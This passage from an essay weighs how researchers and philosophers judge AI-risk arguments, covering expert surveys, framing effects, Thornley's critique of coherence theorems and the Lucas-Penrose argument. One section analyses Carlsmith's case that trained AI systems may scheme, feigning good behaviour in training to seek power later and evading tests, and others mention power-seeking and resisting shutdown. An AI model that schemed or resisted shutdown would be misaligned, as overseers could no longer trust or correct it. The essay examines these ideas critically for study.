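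An experimenter could adapt the four-version design from 2008 by writing one alignment argument in two styles, that of a conference paper and that of a philosophy essay, with a sound version and a version with a faulty step in each. If researchers rated the faulty version higher in the conference style, that would be an allure effect. If they only wanted evidence, they should rate both styles alike when the evidence is the same.

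Researchers can take a philosophical argument seriously when it is presented in a few lines. Grace and colleagues gave machine learning researchers a short summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Fifty-seven per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. In the same survey, 55 per cent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some respondents may have believed both that the problem is serious and that most people who worry about it are confused.

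### Knowing the terms

Perhaps researchers who dismiss alignment arguments have never properly met them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people to find out. About two thirds were academic researchers, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety. Field asked how familiar they were with four terms from alignment research and four from machine learning. These are the percentages who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

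| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **AI alignment problem** | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33 |
| **Scalable oversight** | Supervising systems more capable than people | 58 |
| **Instrumental convergence** | Agents with different goals tending towards the same subgoals | 63 |
| **Coherent extrapolated volition** | What humanity would want if wiser and better informed | 77 |
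| **Machine learning algorithms** | | 0 |
| **Logistic regression** | A basic method of predicting categories | 2 |
| **Empirical risk minimisation** | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43 |
| **Markov random fields** | A way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours | 41 |

In Field's results, 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well and 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, though the abstract gives the impression that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

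People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. More than two fifths of the sample were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", although almost anyone who has trained a network has done it. 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some people who didn't recognise "instrumental convergence" accepted roughly what it means. The familiarity ratings are also self-reported, and Field didn't include an invented term to check for overclaiming. Atir and colleagues' work suggests that some respondents would have claimed to know one.

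People who knew the terms were somewhat less dismissive. The strongest correlation was −0.30, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that they should.

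Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but worry can also lead people to read about alignment. A few safety researchers could account for much of the link between unfamiliarity and scepticism. They rated the statement that risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5, while academics rated it 3.27. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 between familiarity and agreement with the statement.

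People who knew more about Markov random fields, a machine learning topic, were more likely to agree that human-beating AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" (a correlation of 0.28). So the survey supports about equally the claims that reading about alignment reduces scepticism and that technical knowledge increases it.

A larger sample gives less support to the idea that ignorance is the problem. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. The figure comes from an *FAQ* in which AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, defends its methods.

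Field also tested whether a short text could change participants' minds. Each person read an excerpt by Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a control, a news article about preventing misuse of AI. They rated the same statements before and after reading. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect. But only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, so the survey would probably have missed any difference from the control smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations.

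Field sees signs of settled worldviews in this, but a researcher who keeps her opinion after five minutes' reading may also just be behaving sensibly. Some comments show domain training. One participant objected to extrapolating from a graph because the trend towards smaller transistors would eventually make them impossibly short. This is a sound objection to a forecast that assumes a trend never ends. But the participant went on to claim that trends can't be used to predict the future at all, which would also rule out an ordinary forecast of next year's chips.

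### How the wording moves the forecast

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and it gives different wordings of some questions to randomly chosen groups. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the participants gave the years by which this would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The others gave its probability by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree. The first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

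Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" makes a bigger difference. These are the years by which researchers gave an even chance that machines could do all of either:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| **2022** | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| **2023** | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| **2024** | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026, as reported in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That edition has 1,580 usable responses from December 2024.

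An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why people's forecasts for tasks and occupations differ by decades. Before people forecast the automation of all occupations, they had to forecast it for truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such an occupation may well lead people to give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of decades.

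Forecasts also varied with researchers' backgrounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that, in the 2016 survey, Asian researchers expected machines to manage every task in 30 years, while North American researchers expected this in 74.

Respondents in 2023 answered one of three versions of the question about extinction. When asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. When the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, 51 per cent did. The second figure should not be higher, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. But with groups of 1,321 and 661 people, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09). A third group, asked only about the next hundred years, gave lower answers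 than the first, which is consistent.

Medians make these shifts look larger. Many people give estimates such as 5 or 10 per cent, so the median can double when a few more choose 10. According to Portfolio, the median for the general question rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Across all three wordings, the share of researchers giving at least 10 per cent rose from about 46.5 to 51 per cent, a much smaller change than the doubling suggests.

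People also leave out part of the question when they repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, describes the median view as about a 10 per cent chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers had estimated the combined chance of extinction or disempowerment, and some may have thought disempowerment much more likely.

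Researchers can give a risk a 10 per cent chance without considering it their main concern. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. But 37.9 per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and more people named economic and political effects than misaligned goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* also reports that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With 103 respondents, each of the poll's figures is uncertain by up to ten points either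 way.

Even "catastrophe" can mean very different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. The examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is far easier to reach.

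Machine learning researchers, like the ethicists who judged trolley cases, are evidently susceptible to framing. But they have no training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues note of their own respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI to calibrate against. On Kahneman and Klein's account, years of practice without feedback on their forecasts would not make their intuitions more reliable.

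### Counting schemers

Carlsmith, whose text came last in Gates and Burns's study, published the report *Scheming AIs* in November 2023. He asked whether an AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he called scheming. He put the probability at about 25 per cent, assuming that developers use standard methods and that the system has goals and is sophisticated enough to scheme.

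One of Carlsmith's reasons was a counting argument. Whatever a system's long-term goal, from curing a disease to filling warehouses with paper clips, it can do well in training by scheming, which means behaving as its trainers wish until it is free to pursue that goal. Far fewer goals lead to high scores without scheming, because they have to fit what the trainers reward. If schemers outnumber non-schemers among the high-scoring systems, then, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version, in which the number of ways to get a schemer means only that the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody can say why training would avoid it.

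In February 2024 the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in an essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, suppose a network has to answer yes or no to each of 16 inputs and trains on eight of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer the other eight. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but only one gets all eight right. If training were equally likely to produce each one, the network would have a 1 in 256 chance of finding the right one, and on average it would do no better than a coin toss on new inputs.

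Real networks can memorise wrong answers, as Adebayo and colleagues' network did when trained on shuffled labels, but with correct labels they tend to learn rules that work on new data. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possibilities is a bad guide to what training produces. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The counterexample came from technical knowledge. A philosopher could have objected that the counting argument treats possibilities as equally likely, but might not have known that this assumption fails in a well-studied case in machine learning.

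The objection to equal likelihood is an old one in philosophy. The principle of indifference tells people to treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them, but the results depend on how they divide the possibilities. If a square's side is somewhere between zero and two metres, treating all lengths as equally likely gives a 50 per cent chance that the side is under one metre. Treating all areas between zero and four square metres as equally likely gives a 25 per cent chance. Likewise, schemers are a large majority if one counts goals, but one in four if one counts the four types of system that Carlsmith distinguished. Carlsmith arrived at the same figure by a different method.

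Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had made similar arguments himself, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the ways a system could behave when they should have counted the ways to build one, such as settings of a network's weights. Many settings produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. If, in the invented case, 10,000 settings gave the right rule and ten gave each of the 255 wrong ones, a setting chosen at random would follow the right rule about 80 per cent of the time. This way of counting predicts that networks learn, so their success doesn't refute it.

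Nobody knows how many parameter settings would produce a schemer, so we can't conclude that schemers are common. People who expect schemers think that a simple goal, plus the insight that playing along serves it, takes little to specify. Belrose and Pope doubt that a network has a separate part that holds its goal and could hold any other goal instead. If they are right, counting one schemer for each possible goal makes no sense. Whether they are right depends on what it means for a system to have a goal, which experience with networks doesn't settle by itself.

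Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but thought much of his case still held. His looser version doesn't assume all possibilities are equally likely. He also had two arguments about the path training takes, neither of which relies on counting. A system might acquire a long-term goal early for unrelated reasons and begin to scheme once it understood its situation. Or, if its goals were still imperfect, making it a schemer might be the smallest change that raised its score.

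The overfitting example refutes the simplest form of the strict counting argument. It doesn't justify putting the probability of scheming at 0.1 per cent, because rejecting one argument for scheming only returns a reader to the probability she would have given it without that argument. The low figure has to rest on Belrose and Pope's other reasons, especially their view of goals. Carlsmith's 25 per cent is also higher partly because he was estimating the chance for systems that already have goals and can scheme.

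Machine learning researchers probably find the overfitting example more satisfying than philosophers do, because it comes from their own textbooks, but they have reason to ask how closely it fits scheming. They test whether networks generalise on examples held back from training. A schemer would answer those correctly too, and would behave differently only when it judged that it could get away with it. The success of ordinary networks on new data is therefore good evidence that counting functions is misleading, but weak evidence about how often training produces systems that pass every test for the wrong reason.

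### Equal training, opposite verdicts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so their training can hardly explain why they disagree about the danger of AI. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Bengio has compared the industry's current course to Russian roulette. LeCun thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling AI, according to TVW. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times.

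Since people with the same expertise reach opposite conclusions, a reader can't decide who is right by asking which side knows more about neural networks. Their knowledge can still be useful, and the truth need not lie somewhere between their views. Newspapers also seek out people with striking opinions, so the views of a few famous people are weak evidence of how divided the field is.

It would help to know where the Turing Award winners disagree. An interviewer could take an argument like the one about approval and ask each of them how probable each step is, given the steps before it. If they agreed about what training produces but disagreed about power or politics, their shared expertise would be working as it should, and the dispute would be about subjects on which a Turing Award doesn't make them authorities.

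## How philosophers judge technical arguments

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how well philosophers judge technical arguments about AI. The closest study is probably the 2019 comparison of philosophers with graduates in six sciences, which used scientific explanations. The trolley cases contained nothing technical. The rest of the evidence comes from disputes where somebody checked a technical argument that a philosopher had made, believed or criticised.

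Such cases can show that a certain skill was enough to expose a certain fault, or that people with a certain education missed one, but not how often either happens. Disputes become well known because somebody noticed a mistake, so the record leaves out any philosopher who read a bad technical argument, found it impressive and never mentioned it.

### Theorems about rational agents

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety made roughly this argument. Mathematicians have proved that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own standards, than others available to it. A sufficiently advanced AI system won't choose such strategies, so it will maximise expected utility, and systems that do this are likely to seek power and resist being switched off.

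An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses as though it gave every outcome a number, multiplied each number by the outcome's probability, added up the results for each option and picked the option with the highest total. For example, it prefers an even chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, to a certain outcome worth 4, because the first option's total is 5. A strategy is "dominated" if another strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

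In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that these writers had cited. He argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of them establishes the first step:

| Theorem | Result | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Von Neumann and Morgenstern** | An agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
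| **Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey** | Similar results from other conditions | Don't mention dominated strategies |
| **Dutch book arguments** | People whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss | Concern beliefs, not preferences |
| **Cox** | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Concerns beliefs, not preferences |
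| **Complete class theorem** | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Assumes that preferences are complete and transitive |

One of the texts that Thornley quotes gives "Cox's Theorem" and the complete class theorem as examples of real coherence theorems and says that "their proofs are difficult". The proofs are no doubt difficult, but Cox's theorem has no bearing on preferences. A reader who has never looked it up may trust the name as laypeople trusted "base excision repair". By Thornley's account, the mistake went uncorrected for more than a decade.

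The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does concern dominated strategies. Its weak point is the assumption of completeness, that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The assumption sounds too obvious to need defending, since an agent who has to choose will choose something.

### The egg and the wedding album

Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

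No set of utilities can describe her. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar deducted A−. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. Options with no preference between them would need equal utilities, so

u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A−), which gives u(A) = u(A−).

But she prefers A to A−, so its utility should be higher.

Defenders of completeness answer with a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves such a person worse off. In an example Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the owner of the egg knows that a dealer will make her two offers. He will first offer the album for the egg, then the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against accepting either offer, but if she accepts both, she ends up with the egg she started with and a dollar less.

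Thornley points out that her preferences allow her to take both offers but don't require her to. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A, she refuses A− and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has none between the album and A−.

If she knows what choices are coming, the policy won't force her to take something she likes less. Suppose she gives up A for a choice between B and C, and the policy forbids B because she likes it less than A. She would have to take the worse option only if she liked C even less than B. But then she would like both of them less than A, so she would never have given A up.

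This reasoning depends on her knowing the offers in advance. If she swapped the egg for a sealed box that turned out to contain a choice between the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two dollars, the policy would forbid both. Thornley answers that her ignorance would then explain the loss, not a defect in her preferences. That is a fair defence of her rationality, but it is less reassuring about real agents, who seldom know what offers they will get.

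### Was it a mistake?

A critic who replied to Thornley online accepted his logic but denied that people had made the error he described. The critic said that every theorem has conditions and that an English summary always leaves some out. The critic also gave a small theorem of the kind Thornley had said did not exist: an agent that will pay to move from one situation to a second, then to a third, then back to the first can be made to lose all its money. Thornley replied that this rules out only circular preferences, and that maximising expected utility requires much more than avoiding them.

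Much of this disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means, as both of them more or less recognised. But Thornley has the better case on the summaries. A summary can safely leave out a condition that nobody would dispute, but a sceptic would dispute whether an AI system's preferences will be complete. Thornley also points out that writers who had the complete class theorem and its conditions in mind would probably not have cited Cox and Savage as well.

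Another objection is that the policy amounts to a new preference. A woman who always refuses A− after giving up A then behaves as if she preferred the album to A−, so her preferences are in effect more complete than they were. But she refuses A− only because she gave up A. If she had owned the album from the start and had never been offered A, she might still have chosen either the album or A−. No single ranking of the three outcomes could describe her choices in both situations.

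Not all philosophers agree with Thornley about completeness. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that there are compelling money pumps for completeness and for two of the other three conditions. But he defends these conditions as requirements of rationality, while the alignment argument needs a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist them too.

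Thornley found the gap in the alignment argument by comparing what each theorem establishes with what people had cited it for. He didn't need to know how companies train AI systems. Anyone can make this comparison for Cox's theorem in an afternoon. Seeing that completeness is a substantial assumption is harder for someone who doesn't know the distinction between indifference and a preferential gap, which philosophers learn in decision theory. The case therefore supports domain training as well as training in argument. But someone who wasn't a philosopher could also see the problem. The critic had earlier made a similar objection in ordinary English, that nothing in these arguments shows that an AI system must have preferences at all, and Thornley agreed that the points were good.

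### Borrowed mathematics

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody in *Social Text*, a cultural-studies journal whose editors took it for a serious article. The parody claimed that physical reality is "at bottom" a social and linguistic construct. In *Fashionable Nonsense*, Sokal and Bricmont (1998) concede that the hoax alone shows at most something about one journal's standards. They put more weight on the genuine quotations Sokal had built the parody around, and they collected longer ones for the book.

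At a conference in 1966, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan said that a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, "is exactly the structure of the neurotic". When a listener asked whether this was an analogy, he said it wasn't. In 1959 he had described the square root of minus one as an irrational number. Irrational numbers, such as the square root of two, are real numbers that can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers, but the square root of minus one isn't a real number.

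The second error takes some mathematics to spot, but a reader who hasn't studied topology can still notice that, in the first passage, Lacan gave no reason to think the shape of a doughnut has anything to do with neurosis. Sokal and Bricmont say they mostly criticize the mathematics for being irrelevant rather than for being wrong.

Training in argument ought to help protect readers against explanations that only sound good, but Michel Serres, a well-known philosopher of science, is a clear example of a reader who was taken in. The French writer Régis Debray had claimed that Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems of mathematics can prove, makes it a logical contradiction for a people to govern itself. Serres welcomed this as a "decisive contribution", named it the "Gödel-Debray principle" and applied it to the history of science. He could have found reason to doubt the principle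 just by asking what in a society corresponds to an axiom or a proof. Debray later became more cautious, calling "Gödelitis" a widespread disease and his own use of the theorem metaphorical.

In a passage about immigrant workers, the philosopher Alain Badiou brought up the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. He noted that mathematicians can't prove it and concluded in the next sentence that mathematics had shown the triumph of politics over trade-union realism. The jump was so abrupt that Sokal and Bricmont wondered whether some paragraphs were missing between the two sentences.

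Their collection is weak evidence about philosophers in general. They chose the most blatant passages they could find, used the word "philosopher" loosely, and warned against treating the book as an attack on philosophy. They say the writers they quote are most fashionable in the English-speaking world among scholars of literature, cultural studies and women's studies. They also praise work on the foundations of quantum mechanics by Albert and Maudlin, two philosophers who learned the physics they were writing about.

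The reactions to Sokal's collection fit the view that knowing the technical material's field protects readers. His scientific colleagues reacted to the passages with hilarity and dismay, while readers without scientific training said somebody would have to explain what was wrong with the passages. The readers were friends of two critics who had already made up their minds, so this was not a controlled comparison. But it suggests that people can fail to notice an irrelevance that they could, in principle, have found by asking a simple question.

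### Why readers trust what they can't follow

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that readers too often judge texts profound when they have failed to understand them. He attributes this to how people trust authorities and interpret their writing.

A reader can arrive at this judgement by fairly sensible steps. Suppose she believes that 90 per cent of a famous author's passages make sense, and that she is three times as likely to be baffled by a passage that doesn't. If a passage baffles her, the odds that it makes sense drop from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. But she may also believe that a sensible passage which baffles her is probably twice as deep as one she can follow. Its expected depth is then

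0.75 × 2 = 1.5,

compared with 1 for a passage she understands. Being baffled has improved her opinion of the passage. If an unknown author had written it, and she had started from a 50 per cent chance that it made sense, the same steps would give 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and she would think less of it.

In this invented example, the problem is the 90 per cent figure. If she got it from other readers who were also baffled and gave the author the benefit of the doubt, she learned very little from their admiration. Sperber argues that overappreciation can keep growing in a population of such readers. Something similar may have happened with the coherence theorems. Thornley lists many papers and posts that make the claim, one of which refers readers elsewhere for "a good explanation".

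Philosophers may be more prone than most readers to accept explanations that only sound good, because they spend years on difficult books that are worth the effort. A student who gives up on Kant after one baffling page has made a mistake, and her teachers will tell her so. She learns that when she can't follow a respected author, the fault is usually hers. That lesson helps her read Kant, but it can mislead her when a respected author writes about topology, because the fault may be the author's and her teachers may not be able to tell.

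### Gödel and the human mind

Philosophers have also made, and criticised, a more serious argument that uses Gödel's theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could, in principle, generate every theorem. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if such a system F is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, there is a true sentence, usually called G(F), that F can't prove, and F can't prove its own consistency either.

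According to Hilary Putnam's review *Shadows of the mind* (1995), the Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded in 1961 that no computer can simulate human intelligence. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in two books, the second of which Putnam was reviewing. In outline, the argument is as follows. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She can see that F is consistent, so she can see that its Gödel sentence, G(F), is true. F can't prove G(F), so she can do something that F can't, and F doesn't capture all of her reasoning.

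Gödel proved that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this too. To outdo F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and the argument assumes she does. That may be reasonable for ordinary arithmetic, but F is supposed to be a full description of her own reasoning. Nobody has ever written one down, and she can't be sure that it would contain no contradiction. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also mentions the possibility that human minds are inconsistent.

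In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what we should expect, given Gödel's theorem, if some formal system did capture our reasoning. If we should expect to be unable to confirm that the system was sound, then our inability to do so is no evidence against the idea that it captures our reasoning. In a review reported in Sarma's *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), Daryl McCullough similarly describes the theorem as limiting how well we can reason about our own reasoning, not what computers can do compared with us.

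These objections require little logic beyond an exact statement of the theorem. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman lists mistakes by Penrose that a philosopher without Feferman's training would probably have missed. Penrose credited one of Gödel's results to another logician, and one of Alan Turing's to Feferman. He also wrongly claimed that if F is consistent, it remains consistent after one adds G(F) as an axiom.

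Feferman refutes this last claim with an example. He starts with ordinary arithmetic and adds the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". The resulting system is consistent, because arithmetic can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the axiom. Adding G(F) for this system amounts to adding the axiom that the system is consistent. That implies the arithmetic it contains is also consistent, which contradicts the first added axiom.

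Feferman denies that such a list refutes Penrose, though a reader could easily take it that way. He thinks the mistakes should give readers pause, but that correcting them all would leave Penrose's main case unaffected. He has separate objections to the case itself. One is that mathematicians may have ways of recognising that G(F) is true which don't depend on Penrose's view of mathematical truth. Another, which he takes from the logician George Boolos, is that it isn't clear what it would mean for a mind to be a particular machine. A count of technical errors can sway readers much as technical decoration can, since both affect their opinion of the author more than they bear on the argument.

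Feferman also rejected an argument whose conclusion he liked. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this view. People find it easier to see gaps in arguments for conclusions they dislike, so this is good evidence that he rejected the argument because of his training. Outside logic he was less strict with himself. He disclaimed any competence on the second half of Penrose's book, which concerns physics and consciousness, but still called the effort there "entirely quixotic".

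### What a careful reader can't find in the text

In the disputes over coherence and over Gödel, the mistake was in the step from a theorem to the conclusion people drew from it. A reader who states the theorem exactly, including its conditions, has what she needs to find the mistake. Philosophers are well able to do this, especially those who have studied logic or decision theory.

Checking an argument's logic will not expose a false premise about how AI systems learn, because a valid argument can have false premises. Carlsmith's critics showed what was wrong with the strict counting argument by pointing to how neural networks behave on new data, which even a careful reader could not have learned from his text. A philosopher can still notice that an argument needs such a premise and ask what evidence supports it. But if someone she trusts answers in unfamiliar terms, she is about as vulnerable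 to a bad explanation as Sperber's readers.

The same limit applies to Thornley's own argument. He shows that agents with preferential gaps can protect themselves from money pumps, and says they have good reasons to adopt the policy that does so. But this doesn't settle whether training would produce such agents. If developers train a system by giving each outcome a single score, every outcome is better than, worse than or equal to every other, which may push the system towards complete preferences. A language model that learned from human writing might instead pick up people's preferential gaps. Both guesses are plausible, and both are compatible with Thornley's conclusion that money-pump arguments give us little reason to expect systems that maximise expected utility.

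The critic also thought there were plausible arguments, unconnected with coherence, that AI systems will pursue goals. A reader who learned that the theorems don't support this conclusion and decided it was false would be making an error of inference herself.

Machine learning researchers could test for gaps directly. They would look for two options where a system sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, improve one of them slightly, and see whether the system now always picks it. If it does, it was probably indifferent. If it still picks both as the improvement gets a little larger, it probably has a gap, although a system that chooses somewhat at random could behave in much the same way. The researchers could then offer the dealer's two swaps in order and count how often the system ends up with the egg and one dollar less.
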